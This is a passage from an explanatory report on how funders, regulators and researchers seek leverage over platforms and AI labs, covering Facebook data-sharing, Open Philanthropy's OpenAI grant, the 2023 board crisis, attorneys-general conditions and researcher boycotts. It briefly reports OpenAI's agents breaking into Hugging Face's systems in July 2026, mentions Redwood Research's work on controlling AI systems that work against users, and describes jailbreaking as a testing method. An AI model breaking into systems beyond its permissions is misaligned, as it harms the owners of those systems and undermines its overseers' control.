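An outside evaluation for the Hewlett Foundation concluded that it had been premature to pay for research before anyone knew whether the data would come. The obvious remedy is to award grants only once the data exist. That might not have made Facebook move faster, but it would have spared dozens of academics a year of waiting. The Hewlett Foundation's *Taking stock of an initial project to understand social media’s impact* is more positive about the results than Omidyar, which agreed with the evaluators that the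 project had failed. It points out that the council would still fund 29 projects, involving more than 140 scholars in 21 countries, and that the dataset eventually appeared.

Facebook did keep one promise throughout. According to King and Persily, it never interfered in the choice of researchers or asked to approve their papers. But letting academics publish freely was a small concession while they had little to publish. AI evaluators, who also depend on companies for access, could win full publication rights and still have too little information to write anything useful.

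### The missing half of American users

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the full dataset had a serious error. Its US figures left out about half of users, those whose political leanings the company could not infer from their activity. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, who had signed the advisers' protest in 2019, noticed that the numbers did not match a report on popular posts that Facebook had published in August. The company called the error a technical mistake, apologised and said it would correct the data.

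The mistake affected what many researchers were studying. People with a detectable political leaning probably see more political material than others, so a study using these figures could easily have exaggerated how much of it the average American saw. This kind of error doesn't average out in a large dataset, as random noise mostly does. The advisers had warned in 2019 that all findings depended on trusting platforms to supply complete and accurate data, and had asked for independent auditors to check it. Nobody had made an audit a condition of the project, and researchers had been using the faulty figures for a year and a half.

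### Experiments during the 2020 election

By then Facebook had begun a more ambitious collaboration. Tucker and Talia Stroud, of the University of Texas at Austin, chose 15 other academics to study the 2020 American election with the company's own researchers. Facebook (2020) promised not to pay the academics or restrict their questions or conclusions, though it did pay for the study itself. The academics could ask for changes to what consenting users saw, compare those users with others whose feeds stayed the same, and survey both groups about their politics.

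The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, some users saw the newest posts first instead of posts ranked by Facebook's algorithm. Such changes affected what people saw and how much they used the platform, but did not measurably change their political attitudes over about three months. Another paper found that liberals and conservatives saw largely separate political news.

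The academics had also arranged for an observer. Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, attended about 350 online meetings, read internal drafts and emails, and conducted 41 interviews. Writing in *Science*, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but said it was "independence by permission" and should not be a model for other collaborations. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explained how Meta, as Facebook had renamed itself, had influenced the work without dictating any result:

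- Only Meta employees handled the raw data on individual users. The academics could check the code and watch an analysis run on a shared screen.
- Meta could veto work on privacy or legal grounds, and it refused to let the academics invent and test new features that might reduce polarisation.
- Meta's researchers answered precise questions truthfully, but former employees told Wagner they were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used such data.
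- Meta recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and its researchers had expected these to show the smallest effects.

Wagner cautioned that the refusal may have been a misunderstanding and noted that the experiments were also the quickest papers to complete. But whatever Meta's motives, the public first heard about the papers least likely to embarrass it.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to evidence that the key features of its platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed they did. *Science* and some of the academics also objected to Meta's interpretation. Stroud and Tucker had stopped Meta from publishing Clegg's statement before the papers came out.

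The academics defend the project by saying that they had the final say on design and conclusions, and that they could not have run these experiments without Meta. Wagner agreed with both points. The academics' conditions seem to have worked because Meta wanted other scientists and policymakers to believe the results and needed independent authors for that. But those conditions covered the papers, and gave the academics no right to choose which country, period or features they studied.

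They also had no right to a second study. The project was still producing papers in May 2025 (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), but Meta did not arrange a similar partnership for the 2024 election, a complaint made in Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*. The company also closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before that election.

### A legal right to data in Europe

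By 2020, King and Persily had concluded that voluntary sharing was not enough, and they asked European and American authorities to require it. Persily and Tucker proposed compelling platforms to share data and giving them complete legal immunity when they did so under secure conditions. They expected this to change the calculations of company lawyers, who had seen only risk in agreeing to share.

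The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, made data access compulsory, though it did not provide complete immunity. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and gives researchers two kinds of access. Platforms must let qualifying researchers use data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections and public health. For data that is not public, researchers apply to a national regulator, which decides whether they qualify and, if they do, orders the platform to provide access. These researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge.

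A platform has 15 days to object to such an order, and only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative. Facebook had used similar arguments to delay Social Science One for over a year, but under the Act a regulator decides whether to accept them. The maximum fine for breaking the law is 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, or nearly $10 billion for Meta based on its 2024 revenue.

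Researchers had poor access to public platform data in 2025. In October the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made requesting data so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable results. In December it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves and its application process created unnecessary obstacles. The fine also covered misleading account badges and a defective advertising archive. It was far below the maximum the law allows for a large company.

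Applications for non-public data opened only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Regulators have up to 80 working days to decide on an application, so even the earliest applicants could have waited until about the end of February 2026 for a regulator to order a platform to give them data. Researchers then need money and secure computers to use the data, and foundations can supply both. Columbia World Projects (2025), which brought together more than 120 experts from Europe and the United States, set out to identify where public and private funders could meet such needs.

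The law may still not get researchers all the data they need. In *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?*, Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025) argue that platforms have strong incentives to comply only partly, even with rules that everyone has agreed on, and that researchers will also need support from the press, the public and politicians. Incomplete data is also harder to detect than an outright refusal. The 2021 error left out half of a country's users, and an outside academic found it only through a chance comparison.

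## Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and its board seat

Open Philanthropy funded the organization it hoped to influence, unlike the foundations that set Facebook a deadline. In March 2017 it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

### What the grant was for

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Karnofsky would visit about once a week and, with one other director, oversee the lab's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy received no shares. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this broader proposal.

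Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and said the case for the grant depended on it. It thought that if someone built transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on safety. It knew of only two labs, OpenAI and DeepMind, that were clearly aiming for such AI, advancing the field and employing top researchers. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, so it preferred to be close to a lab and react as things changed. Karnofsky planned to argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and for serious analysis of future policy problems.

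Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers could take these ties into account when judging Open Philanthropy's claim that OpenAI's leaders were "highly value-aligned with us", but disclosure could not make it easier for Karnofsky to threaten an organisation where his friends and future brother-in-law worked.

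### What was conditional

OpenAI gave Open Philanthropy a board seat and a share in overseeing safety in return for the grant. The published terms set no other conditions. They did not require OpenAI to meet a safety standard, hold back any research or remain a non-profit, and they gave Open Philanthropy no right to approve changes to the lab's structure.

Renewal was a looser condition. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a fuller one at the end of the three years, when it would ask whether OpenAI was "a significant positive force" for reducing AI risk, or whether the partnership was helping it to become one. Like Nixon's linkage, this condition was vague. OpenAI could guess that behaving badly might put a second grant at risk, but it could not tell which behaviour would count.

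The seat could still have been more useful than a list of conditions. A director can object to plans that nobody foresaw when Open Philanthropy made the grant, and in 2017 hardly anyone could have written a sensible safety standard for a lab. But Karnofsky had no veto, so he would have needed other directors' votes to block a plan.

### How later money changed the funder's position

In 2017 the grant was a large sum for OpenAI. Elon Musk, its best-known early donor, gave $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OPB also reports that the founders had decided they needed a for-profit company to attract talent and raise far more money. OpenAI created one in 2019, under the non-profit's control, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Microsoft later invested $10 billion in cash and computing credits, according to Surf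 Wiki. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

| | Amount | Multiple of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant, over three years | $30 million | 1 |
| Musk's early donations | $38 million | 1.3 |
| Microsoft's investment in 2019 | $1 billion | 33 |
| Microsoft's later investment | $10 billion | 333 |
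| Additional cloud services OpenAI agreed to buy in 2025 | $250 billion | 8,333 |

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by May 2026, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified that month that his shares were worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026), which is as much as Open Philanthropy had given the whole lab in a year.

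The threat not to renew was therefore weak by 2020, when the three years ended. In the bargaining model, V had collapsed because OpenAI had found a much richer alternative funder. Open Philanthropy had never wanted OpenAI to depend on it. It wrote in 2017 that it was comfortable with its share of the budget because the lab had other income, and that funders who provide too much of a grantee's money can be blamed for the grantee's actions or give it distorting advice. These worries are reasonable, but by Emerson's account of power, a funder that avoids making a grantee dependent also gives up leverage over it.

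The board vote did not lose value in the same way, since a director representing $30 million has the same formal power as one representing $10 billion. Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded a competitor, Anthropic. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year but did not represent the funder.

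### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed its president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The four were Toner, the technology entrepreneurs Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They had a clear right to do this because the for-profit company answered to the non-profit's board, and Microsoft had no vote on that board.

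The directors said little publicly except that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. More came out later, much of it in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that Sutskever had approached her with serious concerns, and that the board acted on a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single event (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one.

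Brockman and three senior researchers resigned on the Friday. By Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return, Fortune (2023) reported. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Over the weekend the board refused Altman's demand for new directors and a new governance structure, and on Sunday evening it appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive.

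Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. On Monday nearly 600 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman came back (Zahn, 2023, *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*). Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. By Tuesday at least 725 of about 770 employees had signed (Good Morning America, 2023, *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted*). Altman was back five days after his dismissal, and of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

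### Why formal power failed

The board could decide who ran OpenAI, but it could not make anyone work there. Most of the lab's value lay in its researchers and engineers, so if they had all gone to Microsoft, the board would have had little left to govern.

The employees' letter was an unusually successful case of conditional engagement. The employees made a specific demand and threatened to withhold labour the lab could not replace. Their threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they would lose little by leaving. Unlike job candidates, who each decide alone, about 94 per cent of OpenAI's staff acted together, and they won within days.

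Many employees had a financial reason to sign. GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* noted that investors had been about to buy up to $1 billion of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and that the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Loyalty to Altman and fear for the company surely mattered too, and nobody can say how many people would have signed without the share sale. The board also made the choice to sign easier by explaining so little, since employees deciding whether to give up a lot of money for the sake of good governance would want to know what Altman had done.

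The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, which did not strictly require the company to survive, so they could have refused. But refusing would probably have moved the same people and much of the same research to Microsoft, where no non-profit board would oversee them. For a board worried about safety, that outcome was arguably worse than giving in.

The dismissal had some effect. Altman accepted an outside investigation and did not regain his board seat until March 2024. But these were small gains for directors who had used their strongest power.

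### Whether the seat was worth having

Karnofsky has said that the seat let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. People close to the funder say it led to good changes at the lab, but that confidentiality agreements prevent them from describing any. This may well be true, since OpenAI was small in 2017 and Karnofsky was there most weeks. A director who gets a chief executive to spend more time on safety rarely leaves a public record of it. But outsiders can't check the claim, and other funders can't learn much from it without knowing what changed.

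The seat probably also brought useful information, at least at first. Later directors found it harder to stay informed, because they could ask questions only about things they knew to ask about. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and that this did not surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

Critics think OpenAI gained more from the deal than Open Philanthropy did. Within weeks of the announcement, Benjamin Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that if the money was too small to matter much to OpenAI, the lab must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Later that year, Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence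 Research Institute, a non-profit devoted to AI safety, $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy, 2017), one-eighth of what OpenAI had received over the same length of time.

A related criticism is that the grant sped up OpenAI's race with DeepMind, since $30 million could pay for a lot of research in 2017. Defenders answer that OpenAI would otherwise have found other donors, or turned to investors and set up its for-profit arm sooner. On that view, the grant may have slightly delayed the commercial race. Critics can reply that with less money, OpenAI might have had fewer impressive results to show Microsoft in 2019.

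Neither side can prove what would have happened without the grant. Later investments were so much larger that the $30 million is unlikely to have changed the pace of AI by much, so Hoffman's argument about endorsement seems stronger than the argument about money. By making the grant, a respected safety funder in effect told young researchers that OpenAI was a good place to work on AI risk. Whether that did harm depends on what those researchers achieved there. Some of them left to found Anthropic, which added another competitor to the race.

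Open Philanthropy might have done better to ask for a right that outlasted its payments, such as a say over any change to the non-profit's control. OpenAI might have refused, but the promise would have been easy to make in 2017, when the lab had no shareholders to object. Two state officials obtained a similar right in 2025.

### What two attorneys general could demand

In 2024 OpenAI planned to reorganise so that the non-profit would no longer oversee the business. It needed to satisfy two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates. State law requires both to protect charitable assets. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

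Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. After pressure from her and Bonta, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the non-profit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. Jennings then spent months on the details. Her conditions for not objecting included these:

- The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
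- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The safety and security committee belongs to the non-profit and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and see everything its directors regularly receive.

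California put similar terms into a signed agreement (California Attorney General, 2025). The Attorney General must get 21 days' written notice before the non-profit consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a loss of its power to appoint directors. The Attorney General's office may hire experts to review such a change at the non-profit's expense, and senior company staff must be available to meet with the office every quarter. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

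The attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI that Open Philanthropy lacked. OpenAI could replace a donor, but it could not look for a more agreeable attorney general, and the attorneys general could have sued if it had gone ahead over their objections. Fortune called Delaware's clearance a critical regulatory hurdle for the deal, which also settled Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's technology. The attorneys general's conditions also concerned the same subject as the approval, so they were "germane" in Haass and O'Sullivan's sense.

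Complying also required fairly little change from OpenAI. The California agreement mostly commits it to preserving the powers its safety committee had held since September 2024, and the officials did not require it to delay any model or run any particular test. Their largest achievement was stopping the non-profit from losing control.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The directors did try in November 2023, but the outcome supports his conclusion more than it undermines it. The attorneys general protected the board's formal powers, which the board did not lack in 2023. If the committee halted an important release, employees could still threaten to leave. They would have less reason to than in 2023, since a delay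 is easier to accept than the loss of a popular chief executive, and the committee could point to a written duty to ignore profit. Nobody can be sure this would be enough until the committee blocks a release that OpenAI badly wants.

Donors have had less success in court. Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned the charitable mission he funded. In May 2026 a federal jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

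### Safety funders and labs in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, now seems to take a very different approach to influencing labs than it did with the 2017 grant. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* discourages staff from joining grantees' boards because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with a grantmaker's. The policy suggests that staff attend board meetings as observers or give detailed feedback instead, and it has no special rule for AI labs.

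The money goes mainly to outside groups. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its article *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists results that include Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators use before labs release models, and MATS, a training programme whose alumni often go on to work in AI safety, some of them at the labs. Labs therefore get test data and recruits that Coefficient has paid for, and the article mentions no conditions they must meet in return. This is unconditional engagement, although the public also benefits from better tests.

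Coefficient also pays people to examine labs from outside. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that might work against their users. Because this money comes from outside the labs, Redwood can risk displeasing them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defended this use of philanthropy, saying of companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

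Other philanthropists fund research jointly with the labs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund together with donors such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund pays for independent safety research, including work on evaluations. The Forum, an industry association that the labs founded, has managed the fund directly since the previous administrator announced its closure in June 2025. Outside donors who wanted to make their contributions conditional on a lab's conduct would therefore have to do so within the labs' own association.

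Some safety donors are also investors. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, bought shares in Anthropic in its first two funding rounds. In November 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved $500 million of that stake into a non-profit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. Tallinn led one of Anthropic's early rounds. An early investor can ask for safety terms while a lab still needs the money, as Open Philanthropy could have in 2017, but also profits if the lab grows quickly. Investing also creates a conflict of interest when the donor funds evaluators.

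Tallinn has defended such investments partly as a hedge. If AI advances quickly, his shares gain value and he has more to give away when safety work is most urgent. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out the opposite danger, that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for scrutinising labs when the need for it was growing. Both could be right, depending on why the shares moved. The hedge works if rapid progress pleases investors, but a serious accident at a lab could frighten them and reduce safety funding.

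The sums are now far larger than in 2017. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees could together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but it expects to advise many of these new donors. Much of the money for AI safety may soon come from people whose wealth depends on the labs. These donors would risk some of that wealth if they set conditions that slowed the labs down.

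## Boycotts, job listings and public ratings by AI researchers

People who can't offer a lab a grant can still refuse to work with it, refuse its money or refuse to praise it. AI researchers have tried all three, and their quickest success was against a university.

### The threatened boycott of KAIST

On 20 February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean media suggested the centre was working on autonomous weapons, including armed quadcopters. In early March Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, began asking KAIST what the centre would do. He waited two weeks and then proposed a boycott, according to Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*. Researchers had signed open letters against autonomous weapons before, but those had not targeted a particular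 university.

The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) said its signatories would boycott KAIST until its president assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Until then, they would not visit the university, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI.

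Walsh planned to release the letter on 4 April. When a reporter asked KAIST about it, the president, Sung-Chul Shin, denied any intention to build such weapons. Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* reported that he promised KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity" and repeated the letter's phrase about human control. Walsh at first said this left "some questions unanswered", according to CGTN's *AI experts call for boycotting S. Korea university on developing ‘killer robots’*. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reported that by 9 April the signatories had accepted the pledge and dropped the boycott.

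The pledge was too vague to check. Neither side defined "meaningful human control", and governments discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations had not agreed on a definition either. A drone that picks its own targets after an officer approves the mission might or might not be under such control. Shin said the centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, but navigation software can steer an armed drone as well as a delivery drone. His statement also offered no inspections or regular reports, so the signatories would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or the press.

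It is also unclear whether KAIST changed anything. Discover credited the boycott in its headline with ending a project, but if Shin was telling the truth, there was no weapons project to end and his promise required no change at KAIST. The threat does seem to have produced the promise, since Walsh had asked for assurances for weeks and got them within days of the boycott becoming news. Bad publicity may have influenced Shin as much as the prospect of losing visitors.

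The researchers were in a strong position because a university relies on other academics for joint projects and for its reputation, and it can't easily replace them when leading researchers in 30 countries jointly refuse to work with it. Most signatories would have lost little by avoiding one university, so their threat was believable. The same letter would have put much less pressure on Hanwha, which sells to armed forces. A frontier lab is somewhere in between, because its income comes from customers and investors but it recruits from the research community.

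### Refusing Google's money

Three years later, some academics refused money from Google. In December 2020 the company had parted with Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru said she was fired, while Google said she resigned. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. The next month Luke Stark, of Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 research award from Google, and FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness in computing, suspended the company's sponsorship. In May three groups that support under-represented researchers, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, stopped taking Google's money.

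The researchers lost more from the refusals than Google did. A professor who declined an award gave up $60,000, while Google's parent company took in more than $180 billion in 2020. Google did lose some approval, which is presumably part of what companies hope to gain by sponsoring conferences. But the refusals were mostly protests against something Google had already done, and it was hard to see what Google could do to end them. The KAIST signatories, by contrast, had told the university exactly what would bring them back. In February, before most of the refusals, Google had promised to change how it reviewed research and handled departures, and it did not rehire Gebru or Mitchell.

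### A request with nothing withheld

In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", meaning a promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid "jailbreaking", which is tricking a model into doing what its developer has trained it to refuse, but researchers often have to jailbreak a model to test whether it will help build a weapon. The signatories were partly asking several leading companies to keep a promise they had made to the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

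The letter did not say what the signatories would do if the companies refused, and the signatories had little leverage. A lab that fears embarrassing findings benefits if uninvited testers stop work. In the bargaining model, V would then be negative, and a threat to stop testing would fail however united the testers were. The signatories could have threatened to withhold something else, such as paid testing or help with recruitment, but many of them provided neither.

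After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to some academic research on model safety. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), written by organisers of the letter, examined the policies of seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Some developers paid people who found security flaws, but few protected research on other kinds of harm.

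By the summer of 2026, labs were allowing more outside testing, mostly by people they chose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had partnerships with outside testers and paid rewards for reported flaws. Meta's rewards also covered some catastrophic risks. But some labs paid their testers, and others said little about whether testers were free to publish. A safe harbour would also protect researchers the labs had not chosen, and perhaps would not choose. The organisers now want policymakers to prioritise a safe harbour, which seems sensible because the researchers had little they could withhold.

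### Whether to list OpenAI's jobs

Labs want job candidates, and career advisers can stop referring them. The 80,000 Hours job board directs people who worry about AI risk to employers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Critics had objected to this for some time. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Ellen (2024) complained that the board advertised product engineering and IT support jobs at labs as "handpicked" for people who wanted to tackle the world's most pressing problems. Benjamin, of 80,000 Hours, replied that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles".

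The argument became sharper that spring, after OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its leaders and was disbanded, and reporters revealed that the company had used financial incentives to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. The team had worked on controlling future AI systems much smarter than people. In July, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) called for the board to drop the company altogether. Raemon wrote that OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20 per cent of its computing power and delivered far less. Raemon thought that a few skilled people with a clear plan might still do good there, but that a job board sends people who know little about the company's history. In Raemon's view, a listing also gave OpenAI free marketing and helped it pass off ordinary product work as safety research.

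Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied the same day. He had also lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise the most serious risks, and had already cut OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless lab should protect its models from theft, and that safety research there is useful even if it has little political support within the company. He did not consider a listing an endorsement of the employer. Raemon did not press the objection to security jobs but asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI called work "alignment" when it made no one safer. Barnes said he would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if it changed its stated goal to emphasise safety less.

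Barnes's defence of the security jobs is convincing because their benefit does not depend on OpenAI's good intentions. His defence of the alignment jobs is weaker because it relies on OpenAI's descriptions of its own teams, and a company that has broken a specific promise about computing power may also exaggerate in a job advert. Outsiders can at least apply his test of a year without publications.

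80,000 Hours dropped OpenAI's less safety-related jobs without telling OpenAI what would bring them back, so it was not bargaining. Raemon did consider terms, and would reassess OpenAI if Altman left. Raemon would also give some weight to other senior leaders admitting the broken commitments and holding Altman accountable. These are very large requests to make in return for job listings. Raemon mainly wanted people to stop helping OpenAI, and did not expect the company to agree to the terms.

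Since July, 80,000 Hours' job board has stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because its staff think AI has become much more urgent. The policy, announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), does not mention OpenAI or set any conditions for labs, and the board still judges jobs by their expected impact. 80,000 Hours' separate guide, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), advises against work whose main effect is to speed up AI, with some exceptions, and recommends many safety, policy and security roles. Another board in the effective altruism movement, the *Opportunities Board*, listed a $325,000 OpenAI job in 2026 that involved modelling catastrophic risks.

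### What a candidate with an offer can ask

By the time a lab makes someone a job offer, it has spent weeks on interviews and ranked that person above the other candidates, and the recruiter may have to explain a refusal to a manager. Some people in AI safety therefore argue that candidates should ask for better safety practices at this point, just as they would negotiate their pay. They also argue that candidates who decline should say why, and that those who accept should publicly praise whatever the lab does well.

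The argument is plausible for small requests. Suppose a lab thinks a candidate is worth $1 million more than the next person on its list, and publishing its whistleblowing policy would cost it $100,000 in legal work and inconvenience. Under the bargaining model, the lab should agree if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the candidate will otherwise go elsewhere. If the candidate asks the lab to delay a model at a cost of $50 million, it should refuse even if it is certain to lose the candidate. The lab may instead offer more money, which a candidate who cares about the policy would have to turn down.

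80,000 Hours argues that labs' generous salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent, which gives some support to the idea that V is high. It also argues that the person who gets the offer is probably better at the work than the runner-up, contrary to the common argument that someone equally good would take the job anyway. But the evidence that candidates win concessions is anecdotal. People inside the labs say they have seen it happen, but they don't identify the lab or the concession. Even when a lab grants a request, it may have already been planning to do so.

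Candidates lose much of this influence when they sign the contract. Those who ask for more computing power for safety work should therefore get a written commitment with an amount and a date before signing. Even that may not be enough, as the Superalignment team discovered. Candidates also have less influence if they want a safety job because they think it will do a lot of good, since the lab can guess that they will accept almost any terms.

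### Pledges that bind only when enough people sign

Candidates and employees could ask for much more if they acted together, but nobody wants to resign first and find that no one follows. A May 2026 proposal on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, addressed this with a pledge that binds only if enough colleagues sign. Economists call this an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge donors only if a project reaches its target.

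In the example above, no single candidate could win a delay that would cost the lab $50 million. Now suppose 80 employees, each worth $1 million to the lab, pledge to leave unless it delays the model. The lab would lose $80 million if they all left, so it should agree to the delay if it thinks the chance of that is above 62.5 per cent. With 200 signatories, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. The lab's actual loss could be larger than these sums, because a team that loses most of its members at once may be unable to work at all.

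If the pledge took effect at 40 signatures, the lab would rather lose staff worth $40 million than lose $50 million from the delay, and 40 people would give up their jobs for nothing. A threshold of 1,000 would protect them from this, but the pledge might never reach it. The signatories also have to agree in advance on what the lab must do, and someone they trust has to keep the names secret until the pledge takes effect, or managers could pressure early signatories.

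Signing a conditional pledge is easy while the threshold is far away, so some people who would not resign will sign anyway, and the lab knows this. Courts are unlikely to enforce a promise to colleagues to quit. The signatories could be more credible if they lined up other jobs first, as OpenAI's staff had in November 2023, but they might still have to give up valuable shares. And if they all moved to a competitor, they could punish their old lab without slowing the development of dangerous AI.

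### How the AI Safety Index works

Researchers can also give or withhold approval by publishing grades. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since November 2024. In its summary, the institute says it hopes to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

The July 2026 edition covered nine companies and used 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas they each knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0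 and a C is 2.0.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B | D+ |
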